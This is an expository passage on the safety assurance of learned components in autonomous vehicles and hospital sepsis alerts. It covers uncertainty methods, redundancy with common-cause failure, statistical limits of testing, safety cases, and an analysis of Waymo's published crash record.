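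The simplest example is a pole that a motor must keep upright. When the pole leans 0.2 radians to the right, estimates of 0.4 and zero have the same size of error. But the estimate of 0.4 still makes the motor push the pole back, while the estimate of zero makes it do nothing. The pole stayed up for an average of 234 out of 500 time steps with the ordinary loss, and 492 with the risk term.

The risk function also shows which training examples are most valuable. Corso and colleagues weight each state by the difference between the worst error and no error:

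w(s) = maxₑ ρ(s, e) − ρ(s, 0)

where e is the error. They applied this to a small aircraft that uses a camera to detect other aircraft and then climbs or descends. The cost of an encounter is 150 metres minus the vertical separation at the closest point. Suppose the aircraft will pass at 130 metres if the camera detects the other one now, and at 10 metres if it doesn't. The costs are 20 and 140, so the weight is 120. If it is too late to manoeuvre and they will pass at 10 metres either way, the weight is zero. Training then concentrates on moments when a detection can still prevent a collision.

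The experiment simulated 1,000 encounters that would all end in a near collision if the aircraft did nothing, and it included three training trials for each method.

| Training method | Near collisions compared with ordinary training | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Risk term in the loss | Slightly fewer | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| Training images chosen by risk | 33% fewer | 0.77 | 0.39 |
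| Both | 37% fewer | 0.79 | 0.39 |

The last row perhaps shows the problem with average metrics most clearly. Near collisions fell by more than a third, while precision and recall rose by only 0.01 each. A leaderboard based on precision and recall would have shown almost no progress.

Most of the benefit came from the choice of training images, and risk weighting may not explain all of it. The risk-chosen images showed aircraft approaching nearly head-on, with the same ranges of speed and heading as the test encounters, while the ordinary training images showed aircraft in all orientations. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from training on images more like the test. A fairer comparison would include a detector trained on head-on encounters chosen without regard to risk.

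The method also assumes a given controller, so a new controller requires a new risk function. The calculation ignores false alarms because they don't cause collisions in simulations with only two aircraft. In crowded airspace, a needless climb might bring the aircraft close to a third one. Corso and colleagues say that their method does not guarantee safety and that the systems it produces still need separate testing.

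Four years later, Liao and colleagues used a simpler rule that gives more weight to the parts of an object nearest the car. The weight of a point is (distance to the object's centre / distance to the point)^α. For a truck whose centre is 10 metres away, a point on the near side at 8 metres gets a weight of 1.56 if α is 2, and 2.44 if α is 4. They added this rule to the training of SparseDrive, a model that detects objects and plans the car's path. With α at 4, the rate at which planned paths collided with another object fell from 0.111 percent to 0.078 percent. The nuScenes score also fell, from 52.4 to 51.5, so a team choosing by that score would have rejected the safer model.

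The 30 percent improvement amounts to about one path in 3,000. The figures are averages over ten training runs, and the published results do not include the spread between runs. The model also planned its paths on recorded drives, where other road users cannot react to the car. The rule assumes that underestimating an object's distance is safer than overestimating it. That is reasonable for avoiding a collision ahead, but a car that brakes too readily may be hit from behind.

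### Sepsis alerts and the people who answer them

In a hospital, the "controller" that acts on a model's output is often a doctor or nurse, whose response is much harder to predict than a car's. For example, several companies and universities have built models that read patients' records and alert staff to possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Patients with sepsis generally do better if they receive antibiotics early.

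Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested a sepsis prediction model from Epic, a large supplier of medical record software. They used 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model scored a patient with sepsis higher than one without it 63 percent of the time, whereas Epic had reported 76 to 83 percent. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 18 percent of all stays but missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases. Only 12 percent of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

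Another of their numbers is closer to a measure of benefit. The model flagged 843 hospital stays in which the patient had sepsis, but clinicians had failed to give antibiotics promptly in only 183 of them. In the rest, the alert could have done little to improve antibiotic treatment. The same model, with the same accuracy, might help more on a ward where treatment is slower.

Two studies of TREWS, an alert system developed at Johns Hopkins University, measured how clinicians responded to its alerts. *Factors Driving Provider Adoption of the TREWS Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2022) reported that the system identified 82 percent of sepsis cases. Clinicians evaluated 89 percent of its alerts and confirmed 38 percent of those. *Prospective, Multi-Site Study of Patient Outcomes* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) followed 6,877 patients with sepsis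 at five hospitals whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjusting for differences between patients, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose clinician confirmed the alert within three hours.

This was not a randomised trial, so the difference in mortality does not estimate what would happen if another hospital installed the system. Clinicians who respond quickly may also give better care in other ways, and they may find it easier to confirm an alert for a patient whose sepsis is obvious. The adjustment can correct only for differences that the hospitals recorded. These studies also do not show that TREWS saves more lives than Epic's model, since the Michigan researchers did not measure the effect of alerts on mortality. To measure an alert's effect, a hospital could introduce it on randomly chosen wards and compare how soon patients with sepsis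 receive antibiotics and how many die.

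## Designing a safe system around a component that makes errors

Even a detector chosen for its low expected harm will miss some pedestrians, so engineers have to design the rest of the car to keep those misses from killing anyone. The National Academies committee shows the size of this task by comparing the 97.0 percent accuracy reported for the best computer vision algorithm on ImageNet with a required error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

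### Is 97 percent comparable with one in a billion?

*EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019) reports the 97.0 percent figure as a "top-5" accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. The model's first guess was right only 84.3 percent of the time, so a planner that acts on a single label would face an error rate of 15.7 percent instead of 3 percent. The winner of the 2017 ImageNet competition had already done better on the top-5 measure, with an error rate of 2.25 percent, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

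First-guess accuracy has since risen to about 91 percent. *CoCa* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reported 91.0 percent. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) relabelled the 50,000 images used for testing, and the best of its ten models scored 91.4 percent on the new labels. It also found that about 12 percent of the original labels were wrong, so nobody could use them to demonstrate an error rate of one in a thousand, let alone one in a billion.

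The committee's report gives no unit for the second number, 10⁻⁹. Safety engineers normally state such limits per hour of operation, and in aviation 10⁻⁹ is the limit on catastrophic failures per flight hour. The ImageNet error rate is per image. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a 3 percent error rate would mean 1,080 wrong answers an hour. Most of them would hurt nobody, because they would last a tenth of a second or concern something irrelevant to the car's path. The ratio of 3 percent to 10⁻⁹, which is 30 million, therefore has no useful meaning.

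A fairer comparison starts with how often the system needs the component to be right. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, weight each possible error by how often that input occurs in use:

G = Σ O(x) · 1[N(x) ≠ f(x)]

Here O(x) is the probability of input x, N(x) is the network's answer, f(x) is the right answer, and the last term is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With these weights, G is the probability of failure on demand, a measure from IEC 61508, the general safety standard for electronic systems. If pedestrians step in front of the car twice an hour and the detector misses 3 percent of them, the detector fails 0.06 times an hour. Meeting aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour would require reducing the miss rate by a factor of 60 million. Even a limit a thousand times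 looser would require reducing it by a factor of 60,000.

The committee's two numbers are badly matched, but its conclusion that accuracy alone will not close the gap still holds. Even in a period of unusually fast progress, between 2010 and 2017, the winning top-5 error in the ImageNet competition fell by a factor of only about 12. Training also cannot remove all the remaining error, because some figures are too dark for the camera to distinguish.

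### Safeguards around the component

Additional sensors are the most obvious safeguard. Besides radar, engineers can use lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

Engineers can also restrict the system's operational domain. The supplier's detector from the earlier example erred on 12 percent of wet streets at night. If the car never drives on them, its expected error rate falls from 4.7 percent of scenes to 2.8 percent. But the car has to recognise those conditions, and the National Academies committee warns that a detector that checks whether the car has left its domain also makes errors if it relies on a learned component. If the car failed to recognise one wet night in twenty, the average error rate would rise only to about 2.9 percent. The real figure could be higher, because the wet nights that the car fails to recognise may also be those on which it misses pedestrians.

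When the car is unsure, it can slow down. In the committee's example, the vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car should approach slowly until it can recognise the object, and at night it might also turn up its headlights. If the object is unfamiliar and looks capable of moving, the car should leave a very large margin. On the wet road, the car needs 43 metres to stop from 60 km/h but only 17.5 metres from 36 km/h, so slowing down gives the detector more images, taken from closer, before the car has to brake.

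A runtime monitor checks the system while it operates. In ordinary software, monitors use fixed rules to detect crashes and hardware errors. Mohseni and colleagues point out that predicting a learned model's errors is a different kind of problem, since the software's output can be the same when it misses a pedestrian as when the road is empty. Engineers can instead monitor the consequences of errors. For example, a rule could compare the car's stopping distance with the distance the radar measures to the nearest object in the lane. If the margin gets too small, a simple fallback controller takes over and brakes. The fallback needs no learned parts, so engineers can analyse it much more thoroughly than the main planner.

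The fallback must take over while it can still prevent the collision. If the monitor intervenes 30 metres from a pedestrian at 60 km/h on the wet road, the car still hits her at about 37 km/h. But a monitor that intervenes too readily will stop the car for harmless objects. The factory emergency braking that Uber's system switched off in Tempe could have served as a fallback.

### Measuring when the component is unsure

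Slowing down when the detector is likely to be wrong works only if the car can identify those situations. Engineers have four main methods for identifying them, and each depends on an assumption that can fail on the road.

**Calibration** makes a model's stated confidence match how often it is right. Neural networks produce a raw score zₖ for each label k, and temperature scaling converts these scores to probabilities with one adjustable number T:

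pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

If "pedestrian" scores 4 points more than the only alternative, the model's confidence is 98 percent with T = 1 and 88 percent with T = 2. Engineers choose the T that best fits some labelled examples. The National Academies committee notes that this takes very little data, and that a car can sometimes keep adjusting T on the road, because it can check its prediction of a pedestrian's path within a few seconds.

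However, calibration is an average, so a calibrated detector can still be overconfident in some conditions. Of the scenes where the detector reports 90 percent confidence, four-fifths might be in daylight, with 97.5 percent of labels right, and one-fifth at night, with 60 percent right. The detector would then be calibrated overall but overconfident at night. If the mix of scenes changed, it would no longer be calibrated overall either.

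Conformal prediction replaces a classifier's single label with a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 99 percent.

1. Collect 999 labelled examples that the model has not trained on.
2. For each example, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right label. A high result means that the model did badly.
3. Sort the results and take the 990th smallest as the threshold. The general rule is to take number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of examples and α is the tolerated error rate.
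4. For each new image, include every label whose result is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.93, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 7 percent. If the model assigns an object probabilities of 60 percent for pedestrian, 25 percent for cyclist, 10 percent for signpost and 5 percent for shadow, the set contains the first three labels. A cautious planner would slow down, because the set includes people.

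The guarantee holds for any model, however poor, as long as the new image is exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning roughly that they come from the same source in no special order. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. The guarantee also holds only on average across all images. If one scene in a hundred shows a pedestrian at night, the sets could omit the pedestrian in every such scene and still be right 99 percent of the time. Engineers can calibrate each scenario separately, but for 99 percent they need at least 99 examples of each. For an error rate of 10⁻⁹, they would need at least 999,999,999 of each. With fewer, they would have to put every label in every set to keep the guarantee.

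**Abstention** means giving no answer when the component's uncertainty is above a threshold. Suppose a detector makes 30 errors on 1,000 images, and 24 of them are among the 100 images on which it is least confident. If it abstains on those 100, it makes 6 errors on the other 900, and its error rate falls from 3 percent to about 0.7 percent. This works only if most errors come with low confidence. Mohseni and colleagues report that the probabilities from deep networks do not fully represent uncertainty, so a monitor that relies on them is not guaranteed to catch failures. The system also needs a safe action to take when the component abstains. A medical tool can refer the scan to a doctor, but a car that processes ten images a second and abstains on a tenth of them must handle a missing answer about once a second.

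**Novelty detection** raises an alarm for kinds of input that were absent from training. It compares the network's internal representation of a new object with those of familiar objects. The committee calls deep networks "lazy" because they learn only the features that their training task requires. If a network has learned to tell pedestrians from cars mainly by their upright shape, it may represent a person lying in the road much like a car, in which case the alarm will not sound. Training on more varied data helps but does not guarantee that the network will detect every new kind of object.

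| Method | What it guarantees | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | On average, stated confidence matches the share of correct answers | A different mix of scenes; errors concentrated in one scenario |
| Conformal prediction | On average, the set contains the right label at least as often as promised | New inputs that differ from the calibration examples |
| Abstention | Nothing by itself, though it can lower the error rate on the remaining inputs | Confident errors; no safe action without an answer |
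| Novelty detection | Nothing | New objects that differ in ways the network never learned to represent |

### Redundancy and shared causes

Redundancy could bring much larger improvements than any of these methods. Suppose a car has three channels for detecting pedestrians, each with its own sensor and software, and any one of them can apply the brakes. Each channel misses one pedestrian in 100. If the failures are independent, all three miss the same pedestrian with probability 0.01³, or one in a million.

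Failures are seldom fully independent, because fog, a shared power supply or a mistaken requirement can affect every channel at once. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure. A simple model assumes that a share β of each channel's failures comes from causes that defeat all the channels together:

P = βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ

Here p is the failure probability of one channel and n is the number of channels, which must be at least two.

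| Channels | All fail together if independent | All fail together if a tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |

When a tenth of failures are shared, three channels fail together about a thousand times as often as the independent calculation predicts, and the third channel adds almost no protection. Engineers would do better to look for the causes of the shared failures. Reducing the shared fraction from a tenth to a hundredth would lower the rate at which all three channels fail together to about 1 in 9,900.

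Redundancy also increases false alarms. If each channel brakes needlessly on 1 percent of occasions, three independent channels together do so on about 3 percent. A majority vote reduces these false alarms, but then two missed detections are enough to prevent the car from braking. Even if the channels are independent, this happens in about one in 3,400 cases.

Cameras, radar and lidar rely on different physics, so they probably share fewer causes of failure than three cameras would. But they stop being independent once their signals are combined. In Tempe, all the sensors fed the same flawed path-prediction software.

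Having separate teams write software does not guarantee that their programs will fail independently either. In a 1986 experiment, Nancy Leveson and the computer scientist John Knight had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification, without working together. In a million random tests, programs failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One explanation is that different people find the same parts of a problem difficult.

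Learned models also seem to share errors. Volkov and colleagues chose two models with different error patterns, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, and found that when the two agreed on an image's label, they were wrong 4.74 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 was wrong on about 22 percent of all images and SigLIP2-g on 11 percent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only about 2.5 percent of images, and they would seldom choose the same wrong label out of 1,000. Mistakes remaining in the new labels may explain some of the 4.74 percent, but probably not all of it.

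Language models also tend to make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Weak models also make a vote less accurate, but even if each model were wrong on 30 percent of questions, a majority vote of 15 models with independent errors would be wrong on only about 5 percent.

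*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three language models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If the errors are equally large, averaging n forecasts leaves this fraction of the error variance:

(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

where ρ is the correlation. For three models and ρ = 0.77 the fraction is 0.85, so averaging removes only 15 percent of the variance, whereas it would remove 67 percent if the errors were independent. Correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3, although that range comes from other research with different questions.

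These studies used language models and image classifiers, so they provide little evidence about how often a camera and a radar fail together. They are stronger evidence against building redundancy from several models trained on similar data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often on the same wrong answer. More accurate models would still reduce each channel's failure rate p, but they might also raise the shared fraction β, and the joint failure rate depends mainly on the product βp.

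### What integrators need from component research

The National Academies committee lists four qualities that researchers should improve so that engineers can build such safeguards.

| Quality | How the car's engineers would use it | State of research |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty quantification | To slow the car when the detector is unsure | Usable for single labels; improvised for complex predictions such as the paths of several people |
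| Traceability and explanation | To trace an error to the training data or to leaving the operational domain | Labour-intensive; virtually impossible so far for the largest models |
| Competence modelling | To raise an alarm at unfamiliar inputs | Methods exist, without a guarantee |
| Robustness | To rely on the detector in rain or poor light | Improving, but far from what safety requires |

The assessments in the last column are the committee's and date from the end of 2024. On robustness, the committee cites RobustBench, a benchmark of images altered slightly to fool a model, where the best accuracy was not much more than 70 percent. Mathematical proofs of robustness were possible mainly for small networks and tiny images. The proofs also usually cover simple changes to pixels, whereas a car has to cope with rain and fog, which are much harder to define mathematically.

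Newer results from Volkov and colleagues suggest that robustness is still a problem. They cut the labelled objects out of the ImageNet photographs and tested models on the cut-outs. The accuracy of EVA-02, their best model on whole images, fell from 91.4 to 58.0 percent. Gemma 4, a general-purpose model that was 16 points behind EVA-02 on whole images, scored 59.7 percent on the cut-outs. Cut-outs are an artificial test, and many of these objects were small, but the result shows that the best model on the standard test can lose its lead when the surroundings are removed. This matters to an engineer whose detector must find people in unusual places.

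The redundancy calculation shows that the committee's list should also include which inputs a component gets wrong and whether other components get the same ones wrong. Suppose the car's main detector misses 300 of 10,000 test pedestrians, and the engineers are choosing a second detector as a backup. Detector C misses 300, including 100 that the main detector also misses. Detector D misses 500, but the main detector catches all but 20 of those. D is therefore the better backup, although C would rank higher on a leaderboard because it misses fewer pedestrians overall. Researchers could make this comparison possible with almost no extra effort by publishing each model's answer to every test image along with its average score.

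## Gathering enough evidence before and after deployment

A failure rate calculated from a design, like the one for three redundant channels, is only a prediction, so the car maker also needs evidence that the finished car behaves as predicted. The most direct way to get that evidence is to run the car and count failures, but confirming the low failure rates that safety engineers aim for can take impractically long.

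### The rule of three

Suppose a detector finds the pedestrian in all of 300 independent tests. This doesn't prove that it never misses, since a detector that misses one pedestrian in 200 would still have a 22 percent chance of passing all 300. If the failure probability is p, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

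(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n tests without a miss, engineers can be 95 percent confident that the miss rate is below about 3/n. For 300 tests, that limit is about 1 percent. The rule also works when n counts hours or miles. If there is a single failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

For aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the rule requires 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years for one vehicle. A fleet of 1,000 cars running day and night would need 342 years, and one failure would extend that to about 540 years.

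Road deaths are more frequent than that, so gathering enough evidence is easier but still very slow. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated the mileage needed in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that a driverless car's death rate is no higher, a company would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years if they drove day and night at 25 mph. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that it is 20 percent lower than the human rate would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years with the same fleet. Injuries were about 70 times as frequent as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show, at the same confidence level, that the car's injury rate is no higher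 than the human rate.

### Can anything replace the missing hours?

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that nobody can measure such low failure rates in life-critical software by testing. Extrapolating from the improvement engineers see as they fix faults would go far beyond the data. Combining several versions of a program does not avoid the problem, because measuring how often they fail together takes about as long as testing the whole system.

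Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year with a Bayesian argument, which starts from an assessor's beliefs and updates them with the test results. Suppose the assessor initially considers every failure rate equally plausible. After n hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

n / (n + t)

After 10,000 failure-free hours, the probability of surviving another 10,000 is therefore only one half. An assessor who is much more confident than that must have other reasons.

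Those other reasons could be prior evidence, such as a hazard analysis or a good record with similar designs. Suppose engineers are 90 percent sure that the failure rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour, and believe that if it isn't, it is 10⁻⁶. Three million failure-free hours would raise their confidence to 99.4 percent, with a thousandth of the testing that the rule of three requires. But this works only because they had already ruled out every rate in between. A system with a rate of 10⁻⁸ would run for three million hours without failing 97 percent of the time, so the test could hardly distinguish it from one that meets the target. For conventional software, a mathematical proof can sometimes rule out the rates in between, but proofs about neural networks still work mainly for small networks.

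Rare-event sampling saves testing by concentrating on dangerous conditions and then correcting for how rare they are. If p(x) is how often situation x occurs on the road and q(x) is how often it occurs in the test, the estimated failure rate is

(1/n) Σ fail(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where fail(xᵢ) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose a car fails only in fog at night, which accounts for one crossing in 10,000, and there it fails once in 1,000 crossings. Engineers who sampled ordinary crossings would need about 100 million to see ten failures. If they tested only foggy nights, they would need 10,000, and multiplying the observed rate by 1/10,000 would give the right answer of one in 10 million. They have to know how common foggy nights are, though, and they learn nothing about dangerous conditions that they left out.

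Simulation can provide as many trials as such methods need, but its results may not hold on real streets. If every simulated pedestrian wears a bright coat, the test won't reveal that the detector misses pedestrians in dark coats. The National Academies committee calls this mismatch sim-to-real shift. Waymo's *Safety Impact*, a web page on which the robotaxi company publishes its crash record, describes a simulation of fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging evidence about crashes that people cause, but it is little evidence about crashes that only software would cause.

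Even a modest test can expose an unsafe system. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a track in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. It had 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. At that rate, 1,000 miles of representative driving would produce at least one crash about 95 percent of the time.

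Some of the evidence has to come from public roads, and staged release limits the exposure while a company collects it. A company that has driven 3 million miles without a serious injury can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one per million miles. If it limits the next stage to 500,000 miles, the expected number of serious injuries in that stage is at most 0.5 at that confidence level. Littlewood and Strigini's formula is another reason to keep stages short, since under it a system that has run for 10,000 hours without failure has a 91 percent chance of running another 1,000 without one. Some of the remaining risk falls on pedestrians and other drivers, who did not agree to take part in the test.

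### Putting the evidence into a safety case

None of these methods is sufficient alone, so engineers combine them in a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three elements of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, evidence is a set of facts such as test results, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

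Suppose the car maker claims that its car will stop before it reaches a pedestrian on a city street in daylight. It argues that the car will stop if the detector finds the pedestrian in time, the software brakes, the brakes work and the car stays within its operational domain. The supplier has tested the detector on 1,000 independent benchmark photographs of people 45 metres away, and it missed none of them.

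| Claim | Evidence so far | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The detector finds at least 99 percent of people at 45 metres in photographs like the benchmark's | No misses in 1,000 tests, so a miss rate below 0.3 percent | Supported |
| The car's streets resemble those in the photographs | None | Open |
| The software brakes for everyone the detector reports | None | Open |
| The brakes slow the car as specified on wet roads | Track tests | Supported |
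| The car refuses to drive at night | None | Open |

A perfect benchmark score has settled one of the five claims, and the software in Tempe might still have failed the third.

Engineers can use three publications to decide what such a case should contain.

| Document | Publisher and edition | Content |
|---|---|---|
| AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) | University of York, 2021 | Six stages for a learned component: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, with a model argument for each |
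| UL 4600 | UL, third edition, 2023 | The topics that a safety case for a vehicle without a human driver must cover |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | ISO, first edition, December 2024 | A safety process for AI in road vehicles, from data requirements to monitoring in use |

AMLAS, UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 work at different levels, so a car maker might use AMLAS for the detector and UL 4600 for the whole car. The third edition of UL 4600 added autonomous trucks. ISO/PAS 8800 supplements ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, the industry's standard for faults in electronic systems. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is provisional, and ISO later has to renew, replace or withdraw it. None of the three sets a tolerable accident rate, and UL 4600 prescribes no pass mark for a test, so a company could follow all three and still choose a weak target.

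Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias. An engineer whose job is to argue that a car is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is safe, and may explain away evidence that it isn't. The *Nimrod Review* (2009), a British inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found a similar problem after a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. It concluded that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had already assumed it was safe, because the type had flown for about 30 years. Haddon-Cave thought a competent safety case would have identified the fire hazard.

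Leveson's remedy is to have analysts try to show that the system is unsafe. Others propose attaching "defeaters" to each claim, meaning reasons it might be false, and keeping them in the document until someone has answered them. One defeater for the detector is that the 1,000 photographs might be frames from 20 short films. The tests would then not be independent, so the evidence would be closer to 20 trials than 1,000, and the upper bound would be about 14 percent instead of 0.3 percent. A company can also pay an independent assessor to challenge the case, or state in advance which measurements would refute a claim. UL 4600 does the latter through its safety performance indicators. The criticism and the remedies both seem to rest more on accident histories than on experiments, so it is hard to say how much the remedies help.

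### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has published more evidence about a whole system on public roads than any other robotaxi company. The most recent crash-rate comparison it lists as peer-reviewed is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company. It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver and sorts crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

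Waymo has since applied the same general method to 271.3 million miles in five areas, up to June 2026. The counts below follow from its published percentages and differences. The intervals come from standard calculations that treat the human rate as known exactly.

| Outcome | Crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
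| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Chance cannot explain differences this large, so the main question is whether the human baseline is fair. Waymo calculates the baseline from police crash records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For injuries, it also corrects for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that go unreported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82 percent.

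The human baseline also varies widely between cities. Waymo's injury crash rate is similar in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles, but the human rate is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. The larger reduction in San Francisco (90 percent, compared with 71 percent in Phoenix) therefore comes entirely from the higher human rate there.

The serious-injury result is less certain than its interval suggests. Waymo counts such a crash only if it can obtain a police report that confirms the severity. With only three cases, three missing reports would double the total, though the reduction would still be about 90 percent.

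The most useful check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, 68 percent below the rate for human drivers in the same areas and years. The 95 percent interval for that reduction is about 60 to 76 percent. Even if the researchers had missed as many reportable crashes as they found, Waymo's rate would still be 37 percent below the human rate.

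IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4 percent higher. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the smaller reduction in San Francisco may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. The study relies on Waymo for mileage, because the company is the only source, but not for the choice of crashes or baseline.

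Cars that brake abruptly could avoid hitting others while causing more drivers to hit them from behind. Teoh and colleagues found no sign of this overall. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40 percent less often.

The comparison is with average human drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and Streetsblog USA calls this safety bar "way too low". The average is the right baseline for deciding whether replacing today's drivers would prevent crashes, but it is less suitable for deciding whether Waymo's cars are as safe as they reasonably could be. Waymo replies that nobody has good mileage data for sober, attentive drivers.

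An insurance study partly answers this objection. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), injury claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles were 92 percent lower than for the overall driving population and 90 percent lower than for drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. The reinsurer Swiss Re led the study, but in collaboration with Waymo.

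Road speed is harder to account for. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. Slower crashes injure fewer people, so some of the reduction in injuries may come from where the cars drive.

Robotaxis also drive empty between trips, when there is nobody inside to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates that this considerably affects the severity of their crashes. Among comparable crashes, 28 percent of driverless ones and 66 percent of human-driven ones caused an injury. With a passenger in the robotaxi, the figure was 44 percent, which closes about 42 percent of the gap. The estimate rests on only 167 driverless crashes, and occupied trips may differ in route and time of day. Waymo points out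 that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. That answers the concern well for crash rates, so the airbag figure is the better one to quote.

It is not yet known whether Waymo's cars reduce deaths. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, so even zero deaths over that distance would barely show an improvement. Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles to compare deaths statistically and does not report them separately.

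Counting whole-vehicle crashes also captures failures that tests of driving software don't cover. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes, and the one most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off.

### When the system or its surroundings change

The rule of three assumes that every trial tests the same system. Waymo combines miles from many software versions, which is reasonable for measuring the effect of the service as a whole. But a new version starts with no miles of its own. To show that it causes fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, who have 0.21 per million miles, it would have to drive about 14 million miles without one. Waymo's mileage totals imply that the fleet covered at least 3.5 million miles a week in the first half of 2026, so this would take about four weeks. The same test for deaths would take about a year and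 a half, and the company would probably have released several more versions by then.

Evidence gathered before a system is changed is still useful if engineers can show that the change does not affect it. In conventional software, they can often trace which functions a change touches. Retraining a network may alter all of its parameters, so it can start to fail on inputs it used to handle. Suppose a pedestrian detector missed 300 of 10,000 test pedestrians before retraining and 270 after. Retraining might have fixed 110 of the old misses and introduced 80 new ones. Engineers should look at those 80 before releasing the new detector, since they might all be children or people in wheelchairs.

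The safety case shows which claims depend on the changed part. With a new detector, the first claim in the example needs to be checked again, and perhaps the third if the braking software relied on how the old detector behaved, but the track tests of the brakes remain valid. This works only if the company knows about the change. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on models run by another company, which may update them without notice.

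Distribution shift can invalidate evidence even if the software doesn't change. Waymo's published comparison excludes freeways, and none of the five areas it covers has much snow. A company that wanted to operate in a snowy city could use the record as evidence about its engineering process, but it would need new evidence about braking distances and sensors covered in slush. Shift can also happen within a city, for instance when roadworks force pedestrians off the sidewalk.

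### What monitoring has to record

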